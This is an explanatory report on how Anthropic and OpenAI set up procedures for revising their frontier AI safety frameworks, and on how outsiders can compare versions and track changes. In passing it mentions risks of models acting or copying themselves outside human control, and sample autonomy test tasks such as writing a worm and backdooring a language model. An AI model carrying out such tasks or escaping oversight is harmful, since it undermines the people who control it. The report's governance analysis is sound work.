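# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Promised to Revise Their First Safety Frameworks, and What Outsiders Could See

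## What a safety framework is and how a change to one can be checked

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The frameworks deal with catastrophic harm, which Anthropic (2023) described as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. They typically cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or copy themselves outside human control.

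Three developers wrote the first frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed on 18 December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework that it labelled a "beta". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It advised Anthropic on the first RSP under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

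Under the frameworks, if a model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), the company must have stronger safeguards ready or hold the model back. Anthropic arranged its safeguards in numbered tiers, the AI Safety Levels, and committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the next tier's requirements. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a plain-text copy in an online collection of AI laws and policies.

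No law required any of this at the time, and the companies told readers to expect revisions. Anthropic wrote that if it set rules for every future level at once, they "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and its framework as a living document. So the worth of a promise to pause depends partly on what the company must do before it can withdraw the promise. If management can replace the text overnight and leave no trace, it can drop the promise as soon as keeping it would hurt the business.

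### The parts of a change procedure

A change procedure is the set of rules in a framework for revising it. It matters whether the same people propose and approve changes, and whether the approver answers to anyone besides the chief executive. Outsiders can read who holds each role, but they cannot see whether the approver has ever refused a change.

The other parts concern what the public is told. A company can announce a new version before it takes effect, on the day, or afterwards. Critics who hear early can object while the old version still applies. If the company announces the change afterwards, it works for a while under rules that nobody outside has seen. Version numbers and effective dates let readers work out which version applied when the company released a particular model, unless the company edits the text without changing the number.

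A changelog lists what differs from the previous version. A procedure may require the list to be complete or let the company choose what to include. Anthropic introduced its list for October 2024 as a description of "the most notable changes", so it was selective. A redline, a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked, lets readers see the changes without relying on the company's selection. A procedure may also require the company to give reasons for its changes and to keep old versions available, since nobody can check the changelog without the old versions.

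Few procedures have every part. A clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and to log the differences. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to explain the differences or to keep old versions on its website. Anthropic usually does both, but it could stop doing either without breaking the clause.

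### Loosening, and changes that leave no mark on the text

A loosening is a change that lets the company do something the earlier text forbade or skip something it required. A change can be a loosening whatever the company's motive, and even if the change is sensible. Replacing a number with a general standard counts as a loosening if the standard could allow some conduct that the number ruled out.

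An unrecorded change is a difference between two versions that neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions. Many of these changes are harmless, and some may make a rule stricter. A company can also loosen a rule openly. The troubling case is a loosening that nobody recorded. Catch-all lines in a changelog make it harder to judge whether a change was recorded. The April 2026 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's policy describes three revisions, then adds that the update includes "minor edits for style or clarity". That description is adequate for punctuation changes, but if one of the edits altered a duty, readers could not use the line to find it, and the change should count as unrecorded.

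A company can also change how it interprets a framework without changing the text. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Whichever interpretation is right, OpenAI did not need to edit the framework to adopt its own, so comparing versions of the framework would show no change.

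Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a milder case of its own in a review of the RSP's first year on its policy archive page. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but the clause does not require the officer to publish them.

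The last route is to put a detail in another document. Anthropic now keeps many of its concrete safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the RSP's rule on policy changes, which requires board approval, covers only the RSP. The Roadmap is "subject to change" under a softer restraint, which is that Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Outsiders can still see some changes, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of one completed goal, its target date and the day the company took it off the list, 19 October 2026. But someone comparing two versions of the RSP has to know to check the Roadmap too. OpenAI also has a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a chapter on how the company changes that document.

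### How to compare two versions

The method is laborious but needs no special access.

1. Obtain both versions, from the company's own files if possible, and note their numbers and effective dates.
2. List every commitment in the old version, footnotes and appendices included. A commitment is a statement of what the company will or will not do; keep hopes and forecasts on a separate list.
3. Find the counterpart of each commitment in the new version. Search by subject, because a rewrite often moves a clause and renames it.
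4. Mark each one kept, tightened, loosened or gone.
5. Look for everything that was not simply kept in the changelog and the announcement.

Starting from the old text is important because someone who starts from the new version or the changelog mostly sees what the company added.

Anthropic's rule on how often to test its models is a simple example. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic undertook to evaluate models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better training methods, and in addition "every 3 months", to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The October 2024 version words the rule differently and puts it under a different heading. In AGORA's copy of that version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a comprehensive assessment is due once six calendar months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work has accumulated. Anthropic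 may therefore go four or five months without testing, whereas the 2023 policy required tests by the third month, so the change is marked "loosened". Anyone could have found this change in the changelog, which records it under "Adjusted evaluation cadence" and gives both intervals and a reason (the short interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones).

The October 2024 text adds that the testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" finish within about a month of falling due. Anthropic had counted a round of tests that finished three days after the old three-month mark as a lapse, but under the new rule a round that finished in the seventh month would be fine. The changelog entry does not mention the extra month, and on its website the company says only that the new policy clarifies an "ambiguous" definition of the interval. A strict reader would probably mark the extra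 month as unrecorded, while a lenient one would accept the website note as a mention, so a comparison should state which standard it uses.

### Where to find old versions, and who watches for new ones

The company is the obvious source for past versions of its framework. Anthropic's archive page, as updated on 29 April 2026, linked to all seven versions of the RSP published by then. It offered redlines for three of them (2.2, 3.1 and 3.2) but not for the large revisions of October 2024 and February 2026, where they would have been most useful. A company can also remove or replace files in its own archive.

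The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, stores dated copies of web pages, so it provides evidence that the company does not control. It captures pages at irregular intervals and can miss a version that was online for only a few days. The first capture of a new text shows only that the change had happened by that date.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory runs AGORA, which is easy to search and was online in June 2026, the latest sign of activity found. Its copies are unofficial. The entry for the RSP carries dates from both 2023 and 2024 but holds only the 2024 text, and in one passage "non-state adversaries" has become "on-state adversaries". AGORA's editors also left out the footnotes. Anthropic's May 2025 revision amended only a footnote, so anyone comparing copies like this one would have concluded that nothing had changed.

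Trackers try to save people from having to watch for changes themselves. The Midas Project's Watchtower lists both changes to AI companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them, so it can catch a new interpretation of unchanged wording, which a comparison of texts would miss. But the group decides what to list and what counts as a violation, and readers have to go back to the documents to check those decisions. Gallagher's article, which discusses a White House proposal of 20 March 2026, refers to several Watchtower analyses and is the latest clear sign found that the tracker is in use.

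ConductAtlas is an automated tracker whose overview page, ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, advertises coverage of 59 AI platforms and still had new entries in October 2026. Its record of OpenAI, in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Governance*, begins only in March 2026, after all the earlier revisions. In July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that was only a new link in the "Keep reading" list at the foot of the web page. The tracked text was eight sentences long, while the framework runs to some twenty pages. The software was evidently tracking the page that links to the framework, so it might have missed a rewritten PDF if the page stayed the same. ConductAtlas (2026) described a September alert that also concerned links around the framework.

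Open Terms Archive checks 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services twice a day, but its collection starts on 11 November 2025, and it is unclear whether it includes safety frameworks. Specialists sometimes publish their own comparison of the old and new versions after a major rewrite, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did for the RSP in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

All of these tools work on documents, but a company's conduct can change while its documents stay the same. Outsiders can sometimes measure such changes directly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) put questions on more than 400 social issues to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek over time and found that their system could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. This method works because anyone can query a public model and count its refusals.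 Outsiders cannot do the same for the tests a company runs on a model before release, which are what the safety frameworks mostly govern.

### Should revision be hard or easy?

The argument for strict rules is that a company has the strongest reason to rewrite a promise to pause when pausing would cost it a great deal of money, which is also when the promise matters. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because the companies' investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate the expense. A slow procedure with an independent approver makes a policy harder to drop. Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the companies set the standards, as the United States does with accounting, where a separate board writes the rules that auditors hold companies to.

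But the companies were guessing when they wrote their first frameworks, and they knew it. After a year, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, judged the risk from each minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Anthropic was judging itself, but the general point holds. When a rule is wrong and hard to change, a company can obey it to no purpose, break it, or interpret it loosely enough to comply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the RSP, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old version to declare that models lacked the abilities that would trigger a slowdown, though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Outsiders should take this seriously even if they distrust the source, because they are far less likely to spot a generous reading of a test result than a change in a framework's text.

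A company may also be willing to promise more if it can easily revise its promises. One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to build an in-house method for breaking its own safeguards that matched or beat everything participants in its public bug bounty could find. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it had only "moderate confidence" of success, and reported in October 2026 that it had met the goal early. The company seems unlikely to have put such a goal in a document it could not easily amend. This is only one goal, though, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

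Much of the disagreement is about approval and delay. Same-day notice, a full changelog, a redline and an archive barely slow a company down, since it can correct a mistake in the morning and publish the marked-up text that afternoon. They also don't stop a company from abandoning a promise, as long as it publishes an accurate redline of the change. Gallagher criticizes the current laws for containing no barrier to weakening a commitment.

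## Anthropic's update process of September 2023

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contains eight procedural commitments. The first, which Anthropic called the "Update Process", sets out the rules for changing the document in three sentences, followed by two notes on the kinds of change the company expected to make. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that its board had formally approved the text, so the board that adopted the policy was also the body that could change it.

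### The clause, phrase by phrase

In the first sentence, Anthropic commits to a process "including approval by the board of directors". The board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that the company had created to elect some of its directors. Management could not change the policy alone, but approval was only partly separate from management because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, both sat on the board. The sentence does not specify what majority the board needs or who proposes a change, though Anthropic added the latter when it rewrote the clause in 2024. The word "including" suggests that the process had further steps, but the clause does not describe any.

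Under the second sentence, updates would be "noted and reflected in this document before they are implemented". Anthropic therefore had to record somewhere that a change had been made, and amend the text itself, before applying the change. It could not work under new rules for a while and publish them later. For outsiders this is the most valuable phrase in the clause, and it covers "any" update, with no exception for small edits. It sets no minimum interval, however, so Anthropic could have posted a new version and begun applying it minutes later.

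The third sentence gives one web address for the most recent version, so readers would always know where to find the current rules. Anthropic did not promise to keep older versions at that address or anywhere else.

The document also has an appendix headed "Version History", with a single entry giving the version number, the date and the words "Initial version". This is the obvious place to note an update, although the clause doesn't mention it or set how detailed an entry must be. If Anthropic had decided to raise the threshold for stricter safeguards from 50% of autonomy tests passed to 70%, it would have had to consult the Trust, get the board's approval, change the number in the text and record the update. An entry reading "v1.1: revised evaluations" would arguably have been enough. Someone with both versions could have found the change in minutes, but someone with only the new one would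 have had no reason to think the figure had ever been lower.

### Incremental changes and the emergency exception

Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new AI Safety Level or slightly changing the tests and security procedures as it learned more.

The other expectation concerned an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governmental authorities, and it would present the case for doing so publicly "to the extent possible".

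The text did not rule out a substantial loosening in ordinary times, though most readers would probably conclude that it did. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, which is a forecast, and described one situation in which it could imagine a larger change, without saying that this was the only one. If the company later made a large change without an emergency, it would disappoint an expectation it had encouraged, but it would not break the clause so long as it followed the steps for approval and recording. The announcement also weakened that expectation, since Anthropic wrote there that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary".

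The emergency exception concerns a dangerous actor, and commercial competition is not among the reasons given for it. A footnote elsewhere in the policy also limits the use of competitors' actions to justify weaker safeguards. It allowed that a model which first needed ASL-3 safeguards could later drop to ASL-2 if defences against the relevant attacks improved or the dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic could not count information available from other companies' language models, because that would invite a "race to the bottom". Under the footnote, Anthropic could relax a particular model's safeguards by applying the policy as written, which would seem to need no update, and so no board vote or note in the document.

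### When training had to wait for a new version

In some situations, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to revise the document before it could continue training a model, even though a company can usually choose when to revise a voluntary policy.

Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a test to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. It also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model should not have been able to cross this sixfold margin between two rounds of testing. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and assess how dangerous the model was.

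The following example of a false alarm uses the sample autonomy test in the policy's appendix, with invented results. The test has five tasks, including writing a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in an open language model. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and the test triggers if the model passes at least half.

1. Partway through training, a model reaches four times the effective compute at which Anthropic last ran its tests, so the company tests it again.
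2. The model passes three of the five tasks. That is 60%, and the test triggers.
3. Anthropic has not finished the ASL-3 containment measures, which mainly protect the model from theft. Training stops.
4. Staff study the model and conclude that the tasks were too easy. They estimate that a model would need ten times more effective compute to become dangerous. Ten is more than six, so the test was "overly conservative" in the policy's sense, and staff confirm that the model is not close to posing ASL-3 risks.
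5. Anthropic writes new tests that take account of what it has learned.
6. The company consults the Trust, the board approves the change, and Anthropic amends the document and notes the update.
7. Training resumes.

If staff had found at step 4 that the model was close to the next safety level, Anthropic would have had to define that level, update the document and put the containment measures in place before it resumed training. If the model had already passed the next level during training, the company would have immediately locked down access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and called in its chief executive and security chief to decide whether to delete them. It would then have held a post-mortem and updated the policy. Anthropic also had to write the tests for ASL-4 before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered, so it could not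 enter the next level without adding to its rules.

This link helped outsiders because Anthropic could not quietly dismiss an awkward test result. It had to change the policy first, and the change had to appear in the document.

But the update in the example would loosen the policy, because a harder test lets a model advance further before training must stop. The board would also vote on it while an expensive training run was paused. Anthropic tried to reduce the pressure this would create by separately promising to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Outsiders would have seen the new version, but they might not have known that a paused training run depended on it, because Anthropic promised to share test results only after it released a model, and then only "where possible".

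Anthropic also left some doubt about what counted as a revision. It wrote that the five placeholder tasks would "almost certainly change substantially", but the appendix does not make clear whether replacing them, as the company later did, required the Update Process.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Legally it is a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve a stated purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

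Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. One was Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. He had helped develop the general idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic had consulted him on its tests for autonomy. He was therefore well placed to judge a proposed change, but he was hardly an independent reviewer of the original text.

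The Trust's formal power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority. Each step would come after a set time or once the company had raised a certain amount of money, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

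The company's charter gives more detail. A blogger obtained it from the state of Delaware in 2024 and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on AI Lab Watch. In a comment on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted the deadline for the last step as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and in May 2024 Time magazine reported that the Trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November.

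In September 2023, however, the Trust had not yet elected any directors. It was due to choose its first that autumn, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, the head of a data company, until May 2024. For roughly the first eight months of the policy, Anthropic had to consult the Trust about any change, but the Trust had elected none of the directors who would vote on it.

Version 1.0 required the board to consult the trustees before approving an update but gave them no veto. The board could approve an update even if all five trustees objected, and the clause did not require it to answer an objection or wait for the trustees to finish their own inquiry. Anthropic said openly that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI".

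Consultation could still have mattered, because the trustees would already have had information about how the policy was working. The policy required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report to them and the board every quarter, listing any failures to implement it, and required the company to send them its test results promptly. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could also request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, although Anthropic could refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. Directors also knew that the Trust would eventually control most of the seats on the board. In 2023, the Trust's influence on a revision depended on persuasion and on this future control. Its role in the policy grew again in 2026.

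### How independent was the Trust?

The main doubt concerned stockholders, because a large enough supermajority of them could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the public information was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did anything stockholders disliked. The threat of a vote could be enough to restrain the trustees. The post criticized Anthropic for not publishing the size of the supermajority or the agreement that governs the Trust, but did not claim that the Trust should have unlimited power.

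Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that nobody was likely to get such a structure right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic also said that it was not yet ready to present the Trust as an example for others.

The charter addressed part of the criticism. AI Lab Watch reported that stockholders could approve a charter amendment altering the Trust if it got enough votes within each of three groups (the founders, the earliest preferred investors and the other preferred investors with votes). They could also approve it with enough of the total voting power, excluding the Trust's shares.

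| | Until one year after the Trust's final step | From then on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' voting shares | more than 50% | 75% |
| Series A preferred shares | more than 50% | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | more than 50% | 75% |
| Or, instead of all three: total voting power | 75% | 85% |

An amendment also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board, which means four directors on a board of five. When the Trust had elected only one director, the other four could have supplied those votes. Once it had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. So the protection, at least against changes to the charter, was weak at first and became much stronger later.

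Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, which addressed AI Lab Watch's concern that these very large investors might easily assemble a supermajority. Israel also said that directors elected by the Trust still owe duties to the stockholders, like everyone else on the board, and no voting rule would change that. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate" and knew of no way for the public to sue if they failed to do so. A board with a Trust-elected majority might therefore be freer than an ordinary board to refuse to loosen the policy, but it would not be obliged to refuse.

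The Trust was also slow to replace trustees who left. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024. Comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* noted that the Trust had not replaced either of them. That left three trustees for Anthropic to consult, and the policy set no minimum number.

The agreement that governs the Trust was unpublished for years. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the current charter for stockholders to override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Later that month, a *Wall Street Journal* article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the Trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. A few days later, Anthropic filed to sell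 shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body". For most of the policy's life, outsiders knew that the board had to consult the Trust but could not read the full terms on which the trustees served.

### What version 1.0 left out

Anthropic did not promise any minimum period of notice, so critics had no guaranteed time to object.

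The process had no public comment stage. Anthropic wrote that it would "welcome input" from other groups working on risk assessment and safety measures, but it did not set a time for that input or commit to responding. An outside expert could write to the company about the current text without knowing that a new version was being prepared for the board.

The clause did not call for a redline, and "noted" is too loose a word to guarantee a full changelog.

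Anthropic also did not promise to publish the Trust's view or to state that the consultation had taken place. A new version of the policy could have looked the same whether the trustees supported or opposed the change. Without a statement from the company or a trustee, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had followed this part of its procedure.

Finally, Anthropic did not promise to give reasons for ordinary changes. It promised to argue its case publicly only if it substantially loosened the policy in an extreme emergency, when secrecy might be easiest to justify. At any other time, it could have recorded a loosening in the version history without explaining it.

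## OpenAI's internal route for changes, December 2023

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's. It let the chief executive decide on changes and the board reverse them, whereas Anthropic's board had to approve a change before it took effect. The framework covers its own revision in a single paragraph, which says that proposed changes go through the same process as decisions about dangerous models.

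### From proposal to decision

The process began with the Preparedness team, which tested OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities and was then led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. The team had to send a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If the Preparedness team or any other team concluded that the framework needed changing, the report had to include a case for the change, with the proposed new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it.

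The best part of OpenAI's procedure is the duty to set out the evidence against a change. Anthropic's 2023 clause has no similar requirement. Unlike a changelog, an account of that evidence would show what the company knew it was giving up, but OpenAI promised to share it only within the company.

The SAG, a group of staff from different parts of OpenAI, then assessed the merits of the case. Its chair forwarded the case to leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated, with copies to the board and the Preparedness team. The chair included reasons and a draft of possible next steps, such as approving the change. Leadership made the final decision, but the board could reverse it or order a different course where necessary.

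### How far each check reached

Leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotated yearly, though leadership could reappoint people for continuity. The chair made any final decisions for the group, so a chair could recommend a change that most members opposed. OpenAI did not require the chair to report the disagreement.

The framework also states, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is arguably reasonable, since an advisory group that could stall a decision could also stall an urgent safety measure. But OpenAI did not limit the exception to urgent or protective decisions, so the chief executive could have approved a loosening before the SAG met. It is also unclear whether anyone would have had to write a case for it, because that duty fell on the teams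 that proposed changes.

A change at OpenAI stood unless the directors acted to overturn it, whereas a change at Anthropic needed the board's approval first. OpenAI set no waiting period before a decision took effect, so directors who objected might have had to overturn a rule that staff were already following. OpenAI did promise to send directors the relevant documents without their having to ask. The promise came a month after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, as TIME recounted. He returned within days, after employees and investors revolted.

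OpenAI illustrated the process with two imagined scenarios. In both, a model's risk rating rises, leadership agrees with the SAG, and the board does not overrule the decision. Neither scenario involves a change to the framework.

### The fast track

If a severe risk developed rapidly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process its report urgently, and the SAG's chair would coordinate an immediate response with leadership. In OpenAI's example, the team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model and then forecasts that the next model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. The SAG and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training that model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high" or below.

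Anthropic wrote its emergency exception with weaker restrictions in mind, while OpenAI designed its fast track for raising an alarm. A team could probably have used the fast track for a rule change too, since the same reports included cases for changes. Such a change would most likely have tightened the rules. OpenAI set no deadline for either the ordinary route or the fast one, and did not require anyone to review a hurried change afterwards.

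### What directors, staff and the public would see

Under the heading "Internal visibility", OpenAI promised to document the framework, reports and decisions and make them visible to the board and within the company, with redactions where it restricted access to research. An ordinary employee should therefore have been able to learn that the framework had changed and who had decided to change it.

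In the governance section, OpenAI did not commit to announcing changes before or after they took effect, listing the differences, keeping old versions online, or even publishing a new version. The closest it came was a line in the launch announcement, "we plan to share updates externally", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The line follows a passage on audits and outside testing, so "updates" may well mean news of that work rather than amendments to the framework.

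OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The auditors' task did not include checking whether changes to the framework followed the procedure.

Outsiders might still have heard about a change from an employee. But in May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for asking departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company, at the risk of losing equity they had already earned. According to TIME, OpenAI later said that it had never enforced these terms and would remove them. While the terms lasted, the people best placed to notice if OpenAI quietly loosened its framework had a reason not to talk about it.

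### "Beta", "living document" and the scorecard

In a post on X quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to ‘override’ the CEO’s model release decisions*, OpenAI called the framework "a living document (currently in beta)". Software companies use "beta" for a version released for testing before it is finished, so readers could expect changes. The rules still applied in the meantime, since OpenAI also said it was adopting the framework. OpenAI gave no date for the end of the beta period.

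OpenAI intended to update the section on risk categories frequently. It expected the list of four categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) to need "expansions", though nothing in the procedure prevented OpenAI from shortening the list.

The Beta remained in place for about sixteen months. In February 2025, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it planned to publish a revised version later that year, with refinements to its risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. The procedure did not require this notice, which came about two months before the revision, but critics had no draft to object to.

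The scorecard was supposed to change much more often than the framework. It recorded a model's risk rating in each category before and after safeguards, and the Preparedness team would update it regularly. The framework's text defines each rating in words, but it leaves the tests that determine a model's rating to the scorecard. In the published Beta, the scorecard is only a template, with "X%" in place of the numbers. (AGORA's plain-text copy omits the template altogether.)

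In one sample test, people try to find DNA suppliers that do not screen their orders. A model keeps its "low" rating if fewer than X% more participants succeed with its help than without it. If OpenAI had set X at 5 and later raised it to 20, a considerably more helpful model could have kept the same rating without any change to the framework's definition of "low".

A change to the scorecard could go through the same people as a change to the framework, because OpenAI listed both among the decisions that the SAG might put to leadership. But OpenAI did not commit to publishing the scorecard. Mowshowitz wanted a commitment to publish the reports, and would have liked real ratings for GPT-4 Turbo, then a current model, instead of a template. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that the company did publish findings with later releases, including GPT-4o and o1. Readers could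 compare the tests between releases, as far as OpenAI described them.

### Following one proposal

In the invented example below, a team wants to remove persuasion from the framework. Under the Beta, a model that can persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent" rates "high", which bars its release until safeguards lower the rating. Removing the category would remove that bar, so the change would loosen the framework. OpenAI did remove persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

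| Step | Who knows about the proposal |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The Preparedness team drafts a version without persuasion. It argues that usage rules already forbid political manipulation. Against the change, it notes that a highly persuasive model could affect elections. | The team |
| 2. The team puts the case in its monthly report. | The team, the SAG, leadership and the board |
| 3. The SAG discusses the case. Most members object, but the chair favours the change. | The same people |
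| 4. The chair forwards the case with reasons and a draft approval. | The same people; the board gets its own copy |
| 5. The chief executive approves the change. | The same people |
| 6. The directors receive the documents and do nothing. | The same people |
| 7. OpenAI records the decision internally. | Staff as well, apart from any redacted details |
| 8. The new text takes effect. | The public, if OpenAI chooses to publish it |

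The board learns of the proposal early in this example because it comes from the Preparedness team, whose monthly report goes to the directors. If another team had made it, the board might not have learned of it until step 4, since the framework does not specify who receives other teams' reports. If the chief executive had decided to act without the SAG, steps 3 and 4 would not have happened.

Outsiders have no guaranteed access at any step. If OpenAI replaced the file on its website without comment, only people with a saved copy could tell that four categories had become three. If the company published nothing, the first clue might be a missing persuasion rating in the safety report for its next model.

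### What commentators made of the board's power

Most news coverage was about the board's power over model releases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* described it as another sign that OpenAI was strengthening its directors. KION's headline, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, went further. The board would have the final say in an open dispute, but the phrase overstates its role in ordinary decisions, which stood unless the directors intervened.

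Gizmodo headlined its article on the new board "OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman ...". The board then consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora. Gizmodo considered them much friendlier to Altman than the previous board, which had included several advocates of AI safety. Altman had lost his seat, so he was not reviewing his own decisions. But the directors knew that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had been prepared to leave with him. Governance experts had already told Fortune (2023) that they were not entirely convinced by the new board.

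Mowshowitz welcomed the directors' explicit power to overrule because it gave them an option short of firing the chief executive. He asked how OpenAI would keep them informed and make sure they felt able to use it. He also wanted people from outside the company on the SAG. His main worry was that the structure had no veto points, so a decision to go ahead needed no more agreement than a decision to stop. He would have required the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board all to approve a potentially risky release. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against flying but could not prevent it.

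The symmetry Mowshowitz described in models also applied to the framework's text, because OpenAI could loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. Giving all four groups a veto over every change would have made tightening harder too. OpenAI could have required unanimity only for changes that loosened a rule, but someone would have had to decide which changes those were, and a large rewrite usually loosens some rules and tightens others.

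### The Safety and Security Committee

In a 21 May 2024 summary of its safety practices, OpenAI (2024) still described the chain as the Beta had, with the SAG advising, leadership deciding and the board overseeing. On 28 May, the board created a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the committee: Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman, who had rejoined the board. Five senior employees, including Madry, were also members. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined both the board and the committee in June.

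This committee was not very independent. Madry led the team that prepared cases for changing the framework, Altman made the final decisions, and both now helped advise the board, which could reverse those decisions. Fortune (2024) predicted that Altman's role would draw scrutiny, because the safety researcher Jan Leike had just resigned and accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

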